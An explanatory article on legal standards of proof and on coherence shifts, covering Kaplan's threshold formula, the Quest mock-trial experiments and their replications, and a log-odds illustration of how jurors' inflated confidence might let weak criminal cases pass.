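# Rising Confidence and the Standard of Proof: Whether Coherence Shifts Let Weak Cases Pass

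## What is a standard of proof, and what is a coherence shift?

A standard of proof is a legal rule about how strong the case for a claim must be before a court may accept it. The rule guides the fact-finder, meaning the juror, jury or judge who decides what happened. Courts need a standard because they have to reach a verdict even though the evidence in a contested case is nearly always mixed. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil claims require much less proof.

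In psychology, a coherence shift is a change in how a person rates pieces of evidence, bringing the ratings closer to agreement with the conclusion that is emerging. The person becomes more confident in that conclusion without receiving any new evidence. This matters in court because the law has no way to measure evidence directly, and judges mostly ask jurors how convinced they are.

### The main standards

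The choice of standard can decide a case by itself, as it did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The boy's lawyer objected that the proof did not go beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed, but said the state's statute required only a preponderance of the evidence. He sent the boy to a training school for an initial 18 months, with possible extensions until he turned 18. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the constitutional guarantee of due process requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every element of a crime, for children as well as adults.

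The New York judge applied preponderance of the evidence, the usual standard in American civil cases. Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal courts in the western United States, jurors must find the claim "more probably true than not true", which means a probability above 50%. Some civil matters with grave consequences for the defendant require "clear and convincing evidence", which lies between the two main standards.

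"Beyond reasonable doubt" has no official numerical threshold. People often read it as a probability of guilt of about 90% or more, though not everyone agrees. McKeown (2022), in *The Crown Court Compendium and the criminal standard of proof*, reports a survey in which the legal scholar Michael Zander asked members of the English public how probable guilt would have to be before they were "sure" of it. Three quarters wanted at least 90%, and 5% would have accepted less than 70%. The respondents had not heard a trial or deliberated with other jurors, so the figures show how people understand the standard beforehand, not how they apply it as jurors. For the United States, Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) likewise conclude from studies of mock juries and surveys of judges that laypeople and lawyers differ widely over what the phrase means.

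Continental European courts instead require the judge to be personally convinced, which the French call *intime conviction*. Article 353 of the French code of criminal procedure, which the Conseil constitutionnel (France's constitutional court) quoted in a 2011 decision, prescribes no rules for when proof is sufficient. Judges and jurors are to search their consciences in silence and answer one question: "Avez-vous une intime conviction ?" According to Engel (2008), in *Preponderance of the Evidence versus Intime Conviction*, the same requirement governs civil disputes. German civil judges also decide on personal conviction. Germany's highest civil court held in its *Anastasia* ruling that even a very high probability is not enough. A judge may start with doubts but must overcome them before deciding that a fact is proved.

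### Where a threshold comes from

In his separate opinion in *Winship*, Justice John Marshall Harlan gave the standard reason for requiring stronger proof in criminal cases than in civil ones. A fact-finder can never know for certain what happened, and so will sometimes be wrong. In a dispute over money, a mistake against the defendant is generally no worse than a mistake against the plaintiff. But convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

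The law professor John Kaplan had turned this thought into a formula in 1968, as the blog Quantitative Jurisprudence recounts, and Harlan cited his article. Suppose the fact-finder puts the probability of guilt at *p*. If she convicts, she is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of convicting is (1 − *p*) × C(false conviction). If she acquits, she is wrong with probability *p*, and the expected cost is *p* × C(false acquittal). Convicting is the less costly choice when

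(1 − *p*) × C(false conviction) < *p* × C(false acquittal),

which rearranges to

*p* > C(false conviction) / [C(false conviction) + C(false acquittal)].

Each cost here means how much worse the wrong verdict is than the right one for the same defendant. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is the preponderance standard. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold is about 0.95, and if it is a hundred times as bad, about 0.99. Doctors use the same algebra to decide when to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

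The formula does not specify whose costs to use. If each juror used her own, the threshold would vary with the crime and perhaps with the defendant. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), reasoning that the parties and the fact-finder must know in advance how the law allocates the risk of error. Drawing on a new English survey, McKeown, Keane and Stares suggest in *Are you sure?* (2026) that juries may need to be told that the standard does not vary with the seriousness of the offence.

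Lawyers often reach the figure of 0.91 by a different, faulty argument. They start from the maxim of William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer," and convert ten to one into 10/11. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, explains that Blackstone's ratio compares the number of errors of each kind, while the threshold formula is based on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The number of errors of each kind depends on the threshold, the base rate of guilt (the share of defendants who are in fact guilty), and how accurately the fact-finder tells the guilty from the innocent.

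For example, two imaginary courts each try 1,000 defendants and convict whenever the fact-finders put the probability of guilt above 0.91. In both courts, the fact-finders' probabilities are exactly right.

| | First court | Second court |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger cases | 400 defendants, each 95% likely to be guilty | 960 defendants, each 95% likely to be guilty |
| Weaker cases | 600 defendants, each 50% likely to be guilty | 40 defendants, each 10% likely to be guilty |
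| Base rate of guilt | 68% | about 92% |
| Innocent people convicted | 20 | 48 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 300 | 4 |

The first court acquits fifteen guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, while the second convicts twelve innocent people for every guilty person it acquits. Both courts have applied their thresholds correctly. To hold the errors at ten to one, each would have to keep adjusting its threshold to the mix of defendants who came before it, which nobody would defend as justice. DeKay therefore finds nothing wrong with probability thresholds themselves and blames the desire for a particular ratio of errors.

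Harlan argued only, and correctly, that a lower standard would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi and colleagues still take the shortcut. They collect Blackstone-like ratios from judges in all fifty states and the federal courts, and propose to calculate numerical standards from them. That works only if a judge who repeats the maxim means to say how much worse one error is than the other, as some may. The 0.91 figure is a reasonable benchmark for anyone who thinks a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, but Blackstone's authority gives it no further support.

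### Standards worded as states of mind

Courts tell jurors how convinced they should be, but do not give them this formula. Courts do not usually give a number either, and English courts have disapproved of percentages in this context.

*Winship* set the pattern of defining standards of proof by the fact-finder's state of mind. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, endorsed the reasonable-doubt standard because it impresses on the fact-finder the need to reach "a subjective state of certitude". Harlan described any standard of proof as an instruction about the "degree of confidence" a fact-finder should have in her conclusions. Trial judges now express this idea in plainer words. Under the Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt*, proof beyond a reasonable doubt must leave jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt. The Michigan Committee on Model Criminal Jury Instructions added a sentence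 with that phrase to its own instruction, effective December 2024. In California, under section 1096 of the Penal Code, a reasonable doubt remains when jurors "cannot say they feel an abiding conviction" that the charge is true.

English judges tell jurors that they must be "sure". The wording goes back to *R v Kritz*, a case of about 1950, in which the Lord Chief Justice said that a jury should not convict "unless they feel sure". Zander (2026) notes in *Reasonable doubt?* that the direction has stayed essentially the same for decades, and calls for an expert committee to consider whether jurors need more help. They may, because a survey by McKeown and colleagues found a serious risk that jurors take "sure" to mean absolutely certain, which is a standard no prosecutor could meet.

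Engel contrasts continental law, which bases proof on the judge's subjective impression, with American law, which treats proof as objective. The contrast is fair for civil cases. Pennsylvania judges, for instance, ask civil jurors to picture the evidence on a balance scale and to find for the plaintiff if it tips even slightly in her favor. (Harlan disliked that picture and thought jurors should ask what they believe most probably happened.) The difference is much smaller in criminal cases, as Engel observes. An American juror who asks herself whether she is firmly convinced is doing much the same thing as a French juror.

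These courts all require more than a feeling. Jurors in the Ninth Circuit must form their belief after a "careful and impartial consideration of all the evidence". French criminal judges may rely only on evidence that the parties have debated before them, a rule the French deputy Marietta Karamanli cites in her *Question écrite n° 50093* to the justice minister. The newer text of Article 353 also requires the court to give reasons for its verdict.

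The U.S. Supreme Court (1994) considered the difference between jurors' certainty and proof in *Victor v. Nebraska*. Sandoval, a Californian sentenced to death for murder, argued that his jurors could have been convinced "to a moral certainty" of his guilt even though the prosecution had failed to prove it. The justices conceded that the argument had force, but they upheld the conviction because the judge had told the jurors to reach their conclusion by comparing and considering all the evidence, so their certainty had to come from the proof.

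That reply deals with the juror who convicts on a hunch or out of dislike for the defendant, but not with one who has conscientiously gone through all the evidence and whose reading of it has shifted along with her verdict. She is firmly convinced, and as far as she can tell, the evidence convinced her. Where the legal test is a degree of confidence, anything that raises confidence makes the test easier to pass. This is partly why the philosopher Larry Laudan has objected to basing a standard on confidence at all.

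### What shifts, and by how much

Suppose a woman finds a dent in her parked car and wonders whether her neighbour did it. His bumper has a scratch that matches her paint, and he was curt with her this morning, but a friend remembers seeing the scratch months ago. At first she thinks the scratch is fairly strong evidence against him, the curtness is meaningless, and the friend's memory is a real point in his favour. Over the day she comes to believe that he did it. By evening she thinks the colours match very closely, the curtness looks like guilt, and she recalls that the friend is often vague about dates. Her ratings of all three items have moved to fit her conclusion, which is called a coherence shift. She is also much surer than she was, and the part of her confidence that comes from the shift rather than the evidence is called confidence inflation.

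Putting a figure on this requires two terms from probability theory. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If there is a 30% chance of seeing a matching scratch when the neighbour is to blame and a 10% chance when he is not, the likelihood ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence makes the claim neither more nor less likely, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. The posterior probability is the probability of the claim after taking the evidence into account. Kaplow, who uses likelihood ratios to analyse legal standards in general, notes that they are much more familiar in medicine than in law.

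Say that before looking at any of this she would have given even odds, 1 to 1, that the neighbour was responsible. Her morning ratings amount to likelihood ratios of 3 for the scratch, 1 for the curtness and 1/2 for the friend's memory. If the three items are independent of one another, she can multiply:

1 × 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5.

Odds of 1.5 to 1 equal a posterior probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%. By evening she is treating the same three items as if their ratios were 4.5, 2 and 1. Their product is 9, and odds of 9 to 1 equal a probability of 90%. If her morning ratings were sound, her evening confidence is 30 percentage points too high.

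It can be reasonable to reconsider a piece of evidence. If the neighbour probably did it, then the friend probably misremembered, and the woman can reasonably conclude that. Her mistake is to then treat the friend's bad memory as a further reason to blame the neighbour. She had already given the friend's recollection its proper weight when she judged that the neighbour probably did it. If she now discounts the recollection because of that judgement, she counts the other evidence twice.

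She is unlikely to notice herself doing this. Engel, drawing on work by the legal psychologist Dan Simon, says such a judgment reaches awareness as an intuition with a level of confidence already attached. Nothing in the intuition shows her how much of that confidence the evidence justifies. Simon (2012), in *More Problems with Criminal Trials*, lists the "coherence effect" among the obstacles to accurate verdicts and adds that fact-finders tend to overrate their own performance and underestimate how easily bias affects them.

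## How does confidence rise while a verdict is forming?

The psychologists who named coherence shifts explain them with constraint satisfaction, a model in which linked beliefs adjust to one another until they fit together as well as they can. If the model is right, the woman with the dented car revised her ratings of the evidence while she was forming her conclusion, not afterward; the ratings and the conclusion influenced each other, and she grew surer as they came to agree.

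Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, trace the idea to the consistency theories of social psychology in the 1940s and 1950s, and quote a metaphor that Milton Rosenberg published in 1968. Rosenberg pictured a person's attitudes as many small metal disks on a large floor, tied together in pairs by strings. Green strings joined things that support each other, red strings joined things that oppose each other, and lifting one disk would raise others with it. Network models of the mind later gave psychologists a way to calculate how such a system would behave.

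### A network that settles

In these models each disk becomes a node, which stands for a proposition such as "the defendant did it" or "the witness saw him". A node's activation measures how strongly the person believes the proposition. In the simulations in Simon and Read's *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (2023), activation runs from −1 to 1, with negative values meaning disbelief. The strings become links, which have positive weights between propositions that go together and negative weights between propositions that clash. Two otherwise unrelated propositions can go together merely because both favour the same verdict.

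In a constraint-satisfaction network, activation flows along every link in both directions. The evidence raises or lowers the juror's belief in guilt, as in the usual picture of proof, but that belief also raises or lowers her belief in each piece of evidence. These adjustments continue until the network reaches a stable state, a process modellers call settling.

Simon and Read measure how well the beliefs fit together with a formula adapted from the physicist John Hopfield's work on networks:

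coherence = the sum, over all linked pairs, of weight × activation of one node × activation of the other.

A pair adds to the score when its two activations agree with the sign of the link, and subtracts from it otherwise.

A toy case needs only three nodes. One stands for guilt, one for a witness who picked out the defendant, and one for an alibi. The link between guilt and the witness has a weight of +1, and the link between guilt and the alibi a weight of −1. The juror starts with the same moderate belief in the witness and the alibi, 0.5 each, and a slight lean towards guilt of 0.2. Her coherence score is

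(+1 × 0.2 × 0.5) + (−1 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

The push on each node is the weight of its link times the activation at the other end. The witness and the alibi push on guilt with +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, so the belief in guilt doesn't move at first. But the slight lean toward guilt pushes the witness up by 0.2 and the alibi down by 0.2. Once they reach, for example, 0.6 and 0.4, their pushes no longer cancel, and the belief in guilt starts to rise and push harder on both items. Suppose the network settles with guilt at 0.8, the witness at 0.8 and the alibi at 0.1. The score is now 0.64 − 0.08 = 0.56, and the juror has gone from a slight lean to a strong belief without hearing any new evidence.

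| | Guilt | Witness | Alibi | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After one small adjustment | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Settled on guilt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Settled on innocence | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

The last row shows a juror who starts with a slight lean the other way, at −0.2. She ends up just as sure of the defendant's innocence, and her beliefs fit together just as well. The settled values are only illustrative. Working programs also feed a steady activation into the evidence nodes from outside, which represents the evidence itself and keeps the network from settling on beliefs regardless of the evidence.

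If a juror followed the rules of probability, a witness and an alibi of equal strength would not raise her confidence. Their likelihood ratios, say 3 and 1/3, multiply to 1, so she should finish with the same slight lean she began with.

Settling is still often a good way to think. Simon and Read give the example of three smudged marks on a page. The first and third could each be a B or a D, and the middle one an E or an F, which makes eight possible strings. Only "bed" is an English word, so a reader sees "bed" at once and then sees the smudges as a B, an E and a D. She is right to reason backwards from the word to the letters, because her knowledge of English adds information that the smudges did not contain. But a juror builds her emerging verdict out of the witness and the alibi, so she gains no new information when she reinterprets them to fit it.

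Simon and Read also compared a network with people. In two experiments on a student accused of cheating, some participants learned that her brother had been killed by a drunk driver, and others that rampant cheating was harming the university. In a network that included the fact about her brother, "did not cheat" settled at 0.72 and "cheated" at 0.45. With the fact about the university instead, the values were 0.31 and 0.80. The values for the incriminating and exculpating facts shifted along with the conclusion, although neither addition bore on whether this student had cheated. The network's final activations correlated at 0.68 with the participants' average ratings. The fit is fairly good, but the researchers chose the nodes and links themselves, and a network that reproduces people's ratings may not work the way their reasoning does.

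### The Quest experiment

Holyoak and Simon (1999) reported the basic experiment in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*. They invented a lawsuit that could reasonably go either way. Quest, a software company, is suing Jack Smith, one of its shareholders. When Quest was in financial trouble, Smith posted a gloomy message about it on an Internet bulletin board for investors. The share price collapsed and Quest went bankrupt. Smith did not know that the company had been developing a product that might have saved it.

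The two sides disagree on six points: whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, whether Smith acted out of spite, whether he broke a company rule about warning management, whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet, and whether the Internet is more like a newspaper (which can be sued for libel) or a telephone system (which cannot).

Fifty-four students at the University of California, Los Angeles, took part. Before they heard of Quest, they rated the same issues in short unconnected stories, each about a different company or person, on a scale from −5 to 5. After a few minutes on another task, they read the case, gave a verdict, said how confident they were that it was the best possible one, and rated the issues again. Thirty of the students also gave a "preliminary leaning" and an extra set of ratings while they supposedly waited for another judge's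 ruling. Holyoak and Simon excluded the six of these students who later switched sides, which left 48 for the main analysis.

Twenty-six found for Quest and 22 for Smith. Seventy-five percent of them gave one of the top two ratings on the five-point confidence scale, and only 5% gave one of the bottom two, although one would expect people to find a case that split them so evenly difficult.

The students' views of the evidence had moved apart. Holyoak and Simon combined each student's ratings into a single score, with positive scores meaning that the ratings favoured Quest. Before reading the case, the students who would side with Quest averaged 0.37 and those who would side with Smith averaged −0.20, a gap of just over half a point. Afterwards they averaged 1.42 and −1.56, a gap of almost three points.

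The correlations among the six issues show how far this went. A correlation near 0 means a student's view on one issue doesn't help predict her view on another, and a correlation of 1 means it predicts that view perfectly.

| Pair of issues, each scored in Quest's favour | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The message caused the collapse; Smith acted out of spite | −0.06 | 0.55 |
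| The message caused the collapse; the Internet is like a newspaper | −0.30 | 0.53 |
| Smith broke the company rule; the Internet is like a newspaper | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| The message was unfounded; the law should regulate Internet speech | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Some of this is sensible, since a student who decides that the message was unfounded has some reason to suspect spite. But why a company failed has nothing to do with whether the Internet resembles a newspaper, and before the case the students' opinions on those two questions were, if anything, negatively correlated. Afterwards, a student who took Quest's side on one usually took its side on the other.

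Holyoak and Simon found one possible reason why students favored one side or the other. Students who later sided with Quest had already agreed, on average, that the law should regulate communications over the Internet (1.96), while those who later sided with Smith had disagreed (−1.09). For some students, that opinion may have provided a slight initial lean like the one in the toy case. Holyoak and Simon had not predicted the difference, and in a small second experiment it was too weak to be reliable.

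The students as a group were almost certainly overconfident. If the case has a right answer, at most 26 of the 48 (54%) found it, yet three quarters were nearly or completely sure of their verdicts. That much confidence would be justified only if a 4 on this scale meant little more than a coin toss. The experiment can't show which students were overconfident, because the researchers invented the case and gave it no true answer. A student who found for Quest with a confidence of 5 may have seen something the others missed. Testing a person's calibration, the match between her stated confidence and how often she is right, requires many cases with known answers.

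The students who stated their confidence twice show the rise more directly. Their average went from 3.36 at the preliminary leaning to 3.91 at the verdict, although they had received no new evidence in between. This looks like confidence inflation, but it fits the theory slightly awkwardly because their ratings of the evidence hardly changed over the same interval. Perhaps people simply report more confidence in a verdict than in something they have been told to call a leaning. The analysis also left out the six students who switched, who were the most likely to have had second thoughts.

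Some students also seem to have misremembered their original ratings. In the second experiment, 19 students rated the issues, decided the case a week later, and after another week tried to write down their original ratings. Smith's supporters had begun at −0.30 but remembered −1.32, while Quest's supporters remembered their original ratings almost exactly. With so few people, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. Simon and Read report that a later study found the same kind of error even when participants could earn money for recalling their ratings correctly.

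### Before anyone has announced a decision

Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance held that people weigh their options impartially until they decide, and only then change their opinions to fit the choice. If he was right, coherence shifts would hardly matter to the standard of proof, because jurors would reinterpret the evidence only after they had judged whether it met the standard.

Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, tested this in three experiments with the Quest case. Students rated the issues at the start, in the middle and after a verdict, and the researchers varied the task students thought they had at the middle rating. In the first experiment, students expected to act as a judge but were told not to decide yet, because a prominent Judge Brown was about to rule on a similar case and a conflicting decision would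 be embarrassing. In the second, they thought they were taking a memory test. In the third, some were preparing to judge, some were preparing to explain the arguments to another student, and some were reading an incomplete version before another student told them the rest.

| What the students were doing in the middle | Students analysed | Gap at the start | Gap in the middle | Gap after the verdict |
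|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for Judge Brown | 47 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorising the case | 120 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Explaining, receiving or preparing to judge | 157 | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

The gap is again the difference between the average scores of students who ended up siding with Quest and those who ended up siding with Smith. In all three experiments, between 74% and 82% of the widening happened by the middle stage, before anyone had been asked for a verdict. In the last two, most of the students did not know they would have to give one. Another 25 students answered the opening questions twice without seeing the case, and their ratings did not shift, so repetition alone does not explain the change.

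This is strong evidence against Festinger's timing, at least if a decision means an announced one, but the students may have privately taken sides earlier. Only 17 of the 341 later gave a verdict that contradicted their leaning, so for most of them the matter was effectively settled by the middle stage. In the first experiment, Simon and colleagues asked half of the students to state their leaning before rating the arguments and the other half to rate first. The order made no difference, but people can take a side without being asked. The distinction matters little for a court, because by the time a juror asks herself whether she is sure, her view of the evidence has already shifted, whether or not she privately decided first.

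In the first two experiments, future supporters of Quest and of Smith already differed in their opinions by a statistically significant amount before they knew the case existed, so some of what they brought to the verdict was opinion they already held.

### Changing one item, or assigning the verdict

The experiments described so far compare people who chose different verdicts, and those people may also differ in other ways. A better test of backward influence is to randomly vary one fact and see which other judgments change. Holyoak and Simon did this in a third experiment, telling some participants that Smith had a record as a conscientious investor and others that he was a financial shark who ruined companies to buy them cheaply. As one would expect, participants who read about the shark ruled against Smith more often and thought worse of his motives. They also judged the other five issues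 differently, including the importance of free speech on the Internet.

In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, Simon, Snow and Read (2004) turned to a criminal case in which an employee is accused of stealing from his company. In one study, they also gave some participants DNA evidence against him. According to Simon and Read's review, the DNA evidence increased the number of guilty verdicts and changed how people judged the eyewitness, the alibi and the likelihood that the suspect had a grudge against his employer.

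The suspect had paid off a credit-card debt soon after the theft. He said the money came from his sister, who had repaid a loan for her flower shop in cash, and that he could not prove it because people in the flower business usually deal in cash. Even the participants' views on whether florists usually deal in cash shifted with the DNA evidence.

Part of this is good reasoning, since DNA evidence that the man was there also makes it more likely that the witness identified him correctly. As with the friend's memory of the scratched bumper, the mistake would be to count the revised identification as further evidence, and ratings taken at the end of the experiment cannot show whether participants did that. The flower trade is a clearer example of a mistake, since a DNA match is little evidence of how florists get paid.

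*Justice at Risk?* (2025), a paper on how information about reoffending risk affects judgments of guilt, describes similar earlier experiments. Participants in those experiments rated an eyewitness identification as stronger when it followed incriminating DNA evidence. Researchers call this the "bias snowball effect".

In another study, Simon, Snow and Read assigned participants a verdict and found that the assignment strongly affected how they evaluated the evidence. An assigned verdict contains no information about what happened, so it gave participants no good reason to think better or worse of a witness. However, I would not treat the size of that effect as a guide to real juries.

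People who are assigned a side may start arguing for it as a lawyer would, which jurors have less reason to do.

In the paper's remaining studies, when participants changed their preferred verdict, their evaluation of the facts changed to match. The pattern of shifts stayed the same when the researchers altered the standard of proof, and when they altered the strength of the evidence and thereby the proportion of guilty verdicts.

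Simon, Snow and Read also found that the participants whose ratings shifted most were the most confident, and Simon and Read say a 2016 study repeated this result. The argument about standards of proof depends heavily on this link, but a correlation gives it only moderate support. People who tend to choose the ends of rating scales will show both large shifts and high confidence, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Confidence can also cause the shifts. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), a comparison of jury verdict procedures, cites research in which mock jurors distorted new evidence to fit their existing beliefs, even after being warned not to. They did so more when they felt surer of the verdict they were leaning towards.

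The toy network behaves in the same way, since the belief in guilt affects the beliefs about the witness and the alibi four times as strongly at 0.8 as it did at 0.2. If shifts and confidence increase each other like this, the correlation between them cannot show how much of a juror's confidence is inflation. To measure that, an experimenter would have to prevent the shifts and see how much confidence remained.

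### Replications and a failure

Simon and Read list coherence shifts that laboratories in several countries have found in financial auditing, gambling, moral reasoning and choices between job offers. Many of the studies come from Simon and his co-authors, though a good number come from a German group around Andreas Glöckner. In their review, Simon and Read aim to unify the research on biased reasoning, and they state that they take the published findings as given.

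Read, Snow and Simon (2003), in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, recruited 334 adults online, not just students, to decide whether an employee had murdered a security guard. About 36% found him guilty. Participants' ratings of the facts shifted towards their verdicts. Their general beliefs, such as how accurately people identify someone they have seen only once or twice, shifted the same way but less strongly.

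In a companion study, 183 people judged whether a young couple would stay together by saying whether they would spend $50 on an engagement present. Judgments about the couple shifted in the same way, but general beliefs about relationships did not. Some participants had first read that the task would reveal their social intelligence, a message intended to make them think harder, but their judgments shifted as much as everyone else's.

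The most searching replication is Carbone's doctoral dissertation, *It Must Have Been Him* (2015). Carbone objected that participants in the earlier studies had rated lawyers' arguments instead of evidence, that the arguments came in a fixed order, and that each argument always favoured the same side. The first objection applies to the Quest case but less to the murder case, where people rated items such as a technician's identification of the defendant. Holyoak and Simon had partly addressed the second by varying which side's arguments came first.

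The third is the most serious. If some people find motive especially persuasive, and the prosecution always has the evidence of motive, those people will tend to convict and to rate the prosecution's evidence highly even without a coherence shift. Carbone therefore gave 306 mock jurors a murder case with six main pieces of evidence, among them fingerprints, a polygraph test and traffic-camera footage, and randomised the order of the pieces and which side each one supported. The fingerprints, for example, could point to the defendant in one juror's version and away from him in another's.

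The shifts appeared anyway. They also affected how jurors interpreted two deliberately ambiguous items, the defendant's phone records and a questionable alibi, which were presented after the jurors had said which way they leaned. Requiring some jurors to write down the flaws the opposing lawyer might see in each piece of evidence did not reduce the effect.

Carbone then ran the experiment with practising public defenders and found no coherence shifts. This single null result is weak evidence that experience protects people from them. Public defenders also work on one side of criminal cases, and may come to the evidence with firmer views than students do.

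Researchers have recently begun to study which items shift most. *Cognitive and Cue-Related Determinants for the Existence and Strength of Coherence Shifts*, a 2026 conference presentation by Scharf, Forst and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people chose between holiday destinations using forecasts from several weather apps. They rated each app's reliability before and after every choice. Ratings did not shift for an app that gave both places the same forecast, as the model implies, because it favours neither option. Ratings shifted most for the apps that people had trusted least at the outset. Whether participants chose by intuition or after deliberation made no difference. The results are preliminary, and may not carry over from apps to witnesses. But they are consistent with Simon and Read's view that weakly held beliefs change more easily than firm ones. If the same is true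 in court, jurors are most likely to change their view of the evidence they had most reason to doubt.

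## Why would inflated confidence let weak cases meet the standard?

Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argued that coherence shifts change verdicts as well as how jurors rate evidence. In his view, jurors skew the facts towards "inflated support for the chosen decision", and so may feel sure enough to convict on weak or ambiguous evidence. He also argued that trial law rests on misconceptions about how people think, and that courts make systematic errors as a result.

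Applied to the standard of proof, his argument has four premises:

1. The fact-finder applies the standard to how sure she feels.
2. She grows surer as her verdict forms.
3. The growth in her confidence does not track the strength of the evidence.
4. Nobody raises the threshold to compensate.

If all four are true, some cases will pass that would have failed if her confidence had been accurate. For this to happen, there must also be cases that fall a little short of the threshold and in which she leans towards guilt.

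### What would prove the premises wrong

The premise that fact-finders go by how sure they feel is partly a legal claim, and courts do word the standard that way. Whether jurors actually decide that way is an empirical question. The premise would be false if their verdicts followed something other than their confidence, for example if equally confident jurors voted differently depending on how many elements of the crime the prosecution had proved. Experiments could also test whether jurors hold to the level of confidence they say they require.

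Coherence shifts affect doubts as well as confidence, so the problem remains even if jurors look for a reasonable doubt, as they are supposed to, rather than consult a feeling. *Thin empirics*, a critique of the evidence scholars Allen and Pardo, warns that the distortion "could lead to dismissing evidence that would otherwise raise a valid doubt". A juror who has come to think the alibi witness is vague can search conscientiously for a doubt and not find one.

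Whether confidence grows is a purely empirical question. Simon would be wrong that it does if people who received no new evidence felt no surer late in the task than early on, or if they grew surer only after announcing a verdict. The Quest studies are strong evidence that ratings of the arguments shift before any announcement. There is less direct evidence about confidence, mainly that the students who stated their confidence twice were surer the second time.

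Testing whether the growth in confidence tracks the evidence is harder. Jurors would be well calibrated if, across a large group of cases in which they felt 95% sure of guilt, about 95% of the defendants were guilty. That would refute the premise that their confidence is inflated. Growth alone isn't necessarily an error, because a juror may start out too cautious and become more accurate as she becomes more confident. Simon and Read call the process adaptive, and say that bias dominates when the network contains beliefs or links that are wrong or carry too much weight.

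The best support for the premise that confidence is inflated is that people who read identical evidence reach very different estimates of guilt. *Standards of Proof and the Probative Value of Evidence in Coherence‐Based Reasoning* (Glöckner and Engel, 2013) used a case about money taken from a safe. Participants who convicted put the probability of guilt at roughly 80% on average, and those who acquitted put it at roughly 40%. Because the evidence was the same, both estimates can't be right. However, researchers choose cases that split their participants, and in an evenly balanced case anyone who feels sure will be overconfident. Growing confidence may do much less harm where most of the evidence points one way.

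The last premise is that neither jurors nor courts compensate for the inflation. A juror could discount her own certainty, but only if she knew it was inflated, and people rarely notice their ratings moving. A court could offset the inflation by asking for more confidence than it wanted. The premise would be false if jurors who had shifted further also demanded more confidence before convicting, or if courts had chosen phrases like "firmly convinced" with the inflation in mind. Harlan's reasoning in *Winship* suggests that courts did not, since he justified the criminal standard by how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Instructions can move the threshold, as Glöckner and Engel found that American model instructions change conviction rates in the intended direction. But they would have to move it far enough to offset the inflation.

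### An illustration with log-odds

How much difference could this make? Suppose, purely as an illustration, that inflation multiplies the log-odds of guilt by a fixed number *k*. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. They are zero at even odds, positive when guilt is more likely than not, and negative when it is less likely. Multiplying them by *k* is the same as raising the odds to the power *k*:

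felt odds = (warranted odds)^*k*.

The juror's confidence is accurate if *k* is 1, and she squares the odds if *k* is 2. A case is worth 81% if someone who weighed the evidence correctly would put the probability of guilt at 81%. The odds of guilt are then 81 to 19, or about 4.3 to 1. Squaring them gives about 18 to 1, so a juror with a *k* of 2 would put the probability at about 95%.

| What the case is worth | How it feels with *k* = 1.5 | How it feels with *k* = 2 |
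|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 81% | 90% | 95% |
| 88% | 95% | 98% |
| 95% | 98.8% | 99.7% |

If the law requires a 95% probability of guilt, a juror with *k* = 2 will convict whenever the evidence supports a probability above about 81%. With *k* = 1.5, 88% is enough. Of every 100 defendants in cases at 81%, 19 are innocent, compared with 5 in cases at 95%. Under Kaplan's formula, a 95% threshold suits a court that considers a false conviction nineteen times as bad as a false acquittal. Jurors with *k* = 2 would convict as if it were only a little over four times as bad. If the threshold is 90%, they would convict in cases where the evidence supports only a 75% probability of guilt.

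Inflation also lowers confidence that is already below 50%. A case that warrants 30% confidence feels like 16%, but the juror would have acquitted anyway. A juror in a civil trial reaches the same verdicts with more confidence, because the threshold is 50%, where the log-odds are zero and multiplying them by *k* changes nothing.

A court could correct for inflated confidence by requiring jurors to feel more certain, but only if every juror inflated by the same amount. With *k* = 2, a 95% standard would become 99.7%, since odds of 361 to 1 are the square of 19 to 1. A juror whose confidence was accurate would then have to acquit even when the evidence made guilt 99% likely.

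These figures also depend on which quantity the juror inflates. Coherence shifts change how people read the evidence, so it may be more realistic to apply *k* to the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds alone. Suppose the juror starts at odds of 1 to 10 in favor of guilt and hears evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 14. The warranted odds are 1.4 to 1, or 58%. If she squares the 14, she arrives at 19.6 to 1, or 95%. The same *k* now allows a much weaker case to meet the standard, and it affects civil verdicts too. Evidence with a ratio of 3.2 should leave her at 24%, but squaring it takes her to just over 50%.

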